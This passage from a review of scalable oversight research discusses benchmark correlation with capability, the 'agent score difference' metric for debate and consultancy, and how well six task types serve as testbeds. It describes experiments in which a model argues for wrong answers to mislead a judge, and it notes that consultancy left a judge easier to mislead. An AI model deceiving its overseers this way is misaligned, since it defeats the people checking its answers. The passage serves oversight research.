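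The correlation was 77.7 per cent for GPQA and 88.8 per cent for QuALITY. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, and Ren and colleagues call anything below 40 per cent low. They conclude that GPQA and QuALITY are capability benchmarks, and that a developer could present an ordinary improvement in a model as progress in safety. They also criticise the research that uses these datasets, much of which they see as an attempt to raise question-answering scores.

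The finding is convincing, but the wider criticism goes too far. A sandwiching experiment needs questions that capable models answer better than weak ones, since otherwise the judge would have nothing to learn from the model. An experimenter should therefore want the high correlation. The important measure for oversight is how much a protocol improves a particular judge's verdicts, which Ren and colleagues did not measure.

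Their warning does apply to anyone who reports only the final accuracy. Suppose a team replaces its judge with a newer model, and accuracy after a debate rises from 70 to 78 per cent. If the judge's unaided accuracy has risen from 60 to 75 per cent, the improvement comes from the better judge, and the contribution of debate has fallen from ten points to three.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object even to measuring how much a protocol improves the judge's accuracy. They imagine a protocol in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. In a small trial on school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, so this judge would be just as accurate without supervising anything, and would still believe the model if it began to lie.

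They propose to measure how much better a model does by telling the truth. An experimenter runs the protocol twice on each question, once with the model defending the right answer and once with it defending the wrong one. Let *p* be the probability that the judge gives to the right answer after the model has argued for it, and *q* the probability that the judge gives to the wrong answer after the model has argued for that instead. Then

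agent score difference = ln *p* − ln *q*

where ln is the natural logarithm. The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to one. The second row of the table below is an example from the paper, and the others are invented.

| Judge | *p* | *q* | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually sees through a lie | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.39 |
| Often falls for a lie | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.29 |
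| Believes everything | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Believes almost nothing | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.69 |

The judge that believes everything rightly scores zero, because a model gains nothing by being honest with it. The last row shows a weakness of the logarithm. This judge is useless as a source of answers, but it scores higher than the one that gives the right answer a probability of 0.8, because the score depends only on the ratio. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version based on squared errors in their experiment, mainly to avoid infinite values, and it also largely removes this weakness. They also report the judge's accuracy separately.

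When two copies of a model debate at the same time, the judge reads the same debate whichever copy is honest, so *q* is 1 − *p*. The new score then increases with the probability the judge assigns to the right answer. The new score makes more difference for consultancy, because the researchers no longer have to assume how often the consultant would lie.

They tested it on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as judge and calculators for some of the debaters. On a scale with a maximum of 2, debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format. A judge working alone scored 1.24, a judge who read one argument scored 1.23, and consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37. Asking the consultant questions seems to have made this judge easier to mislead. But the trial was small, and the problems were so easy that the judge needed little help.

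The measure shares two limits with the older ones. Experimenters still need an answer key to identify the lie, so they cannot apply the measure directly to fuzzy tasks. The experiment also depends on an obedient model realistically imitating a dishonest one. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues add that averages can hide rare disasters, because a single piece of dangerous code may cause serious harm. They suggest also looking at the worst scores.

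### The six kinds of task side by side

The table below rates each kind of task on the five working criteria. The ratings are rough judgements based on the experiments described above, and they apply to the versions of these tasks that researchers have used.

| Task | Measurable gap | Ground truth | Failures point to a cause | Models can do it | Resembles future work | Still in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
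| Physics puzzles | Fair | Fair | Good | Good | Fair | No. There were too few good questions, and people may be poor stand-ins for a model trained to lie |
| Reading comprehension | Good | Good | Good | Good | Poor | Mainly for quick checks. Models can now read the whole text |
| Science exams | Fair | Good | Fair | Good | Fair | Yes, with harder questions or weaker models. Leading models score over 90% on GPQA Diamond |
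| Code | Fair | Fair | Good | Good | Good | Yes. Hard problems remain and models already write much real code, but tests need auditing |
| Mathematics | Fair | Fair | Good | Good | Fair | Yes, for proofs in ordinary language. School problems are too easy, and formal proofs need no judge |
| Work without an answer key | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair | Good | Yes, but mostly to test models' own judgement. Few studies test oversight protocols on it |

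Reading comprehension rates best on the first four criteria, but its results have been among the least reliable for predicting results on other tasks, probably because debaters can often help the judge just by quoting the right passage. Mathematics problems usually have no such passage, so the judge has to follow the reasoning.

There is also a trade-off between ground truth and realism. Work without an answer key rates well on realism but poorly on most other criteria, almost the reverse of reading comprehension. A method that succeeds where the answers are clear may not do equally well where they are not. The method Burns and colleagues tested recovered about half the gap on many language datasets but only a tenth on people's preferences, which have no answer key beyond the raters' own choices.

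Code is likely to remain a useful testbed for longer than science exams, though the two look similar in the table. Once models can answer a set of exam questions, experts have to write a harder set, and it becomes more difficult each time to find people who can check the answers. Programmers can make a coding task harder by using a larger project or a subtler bug, and can still settle many disputes about it by running the program. The tests will contain mistakes, but researchers can find and fix them without having to know more than the model does.
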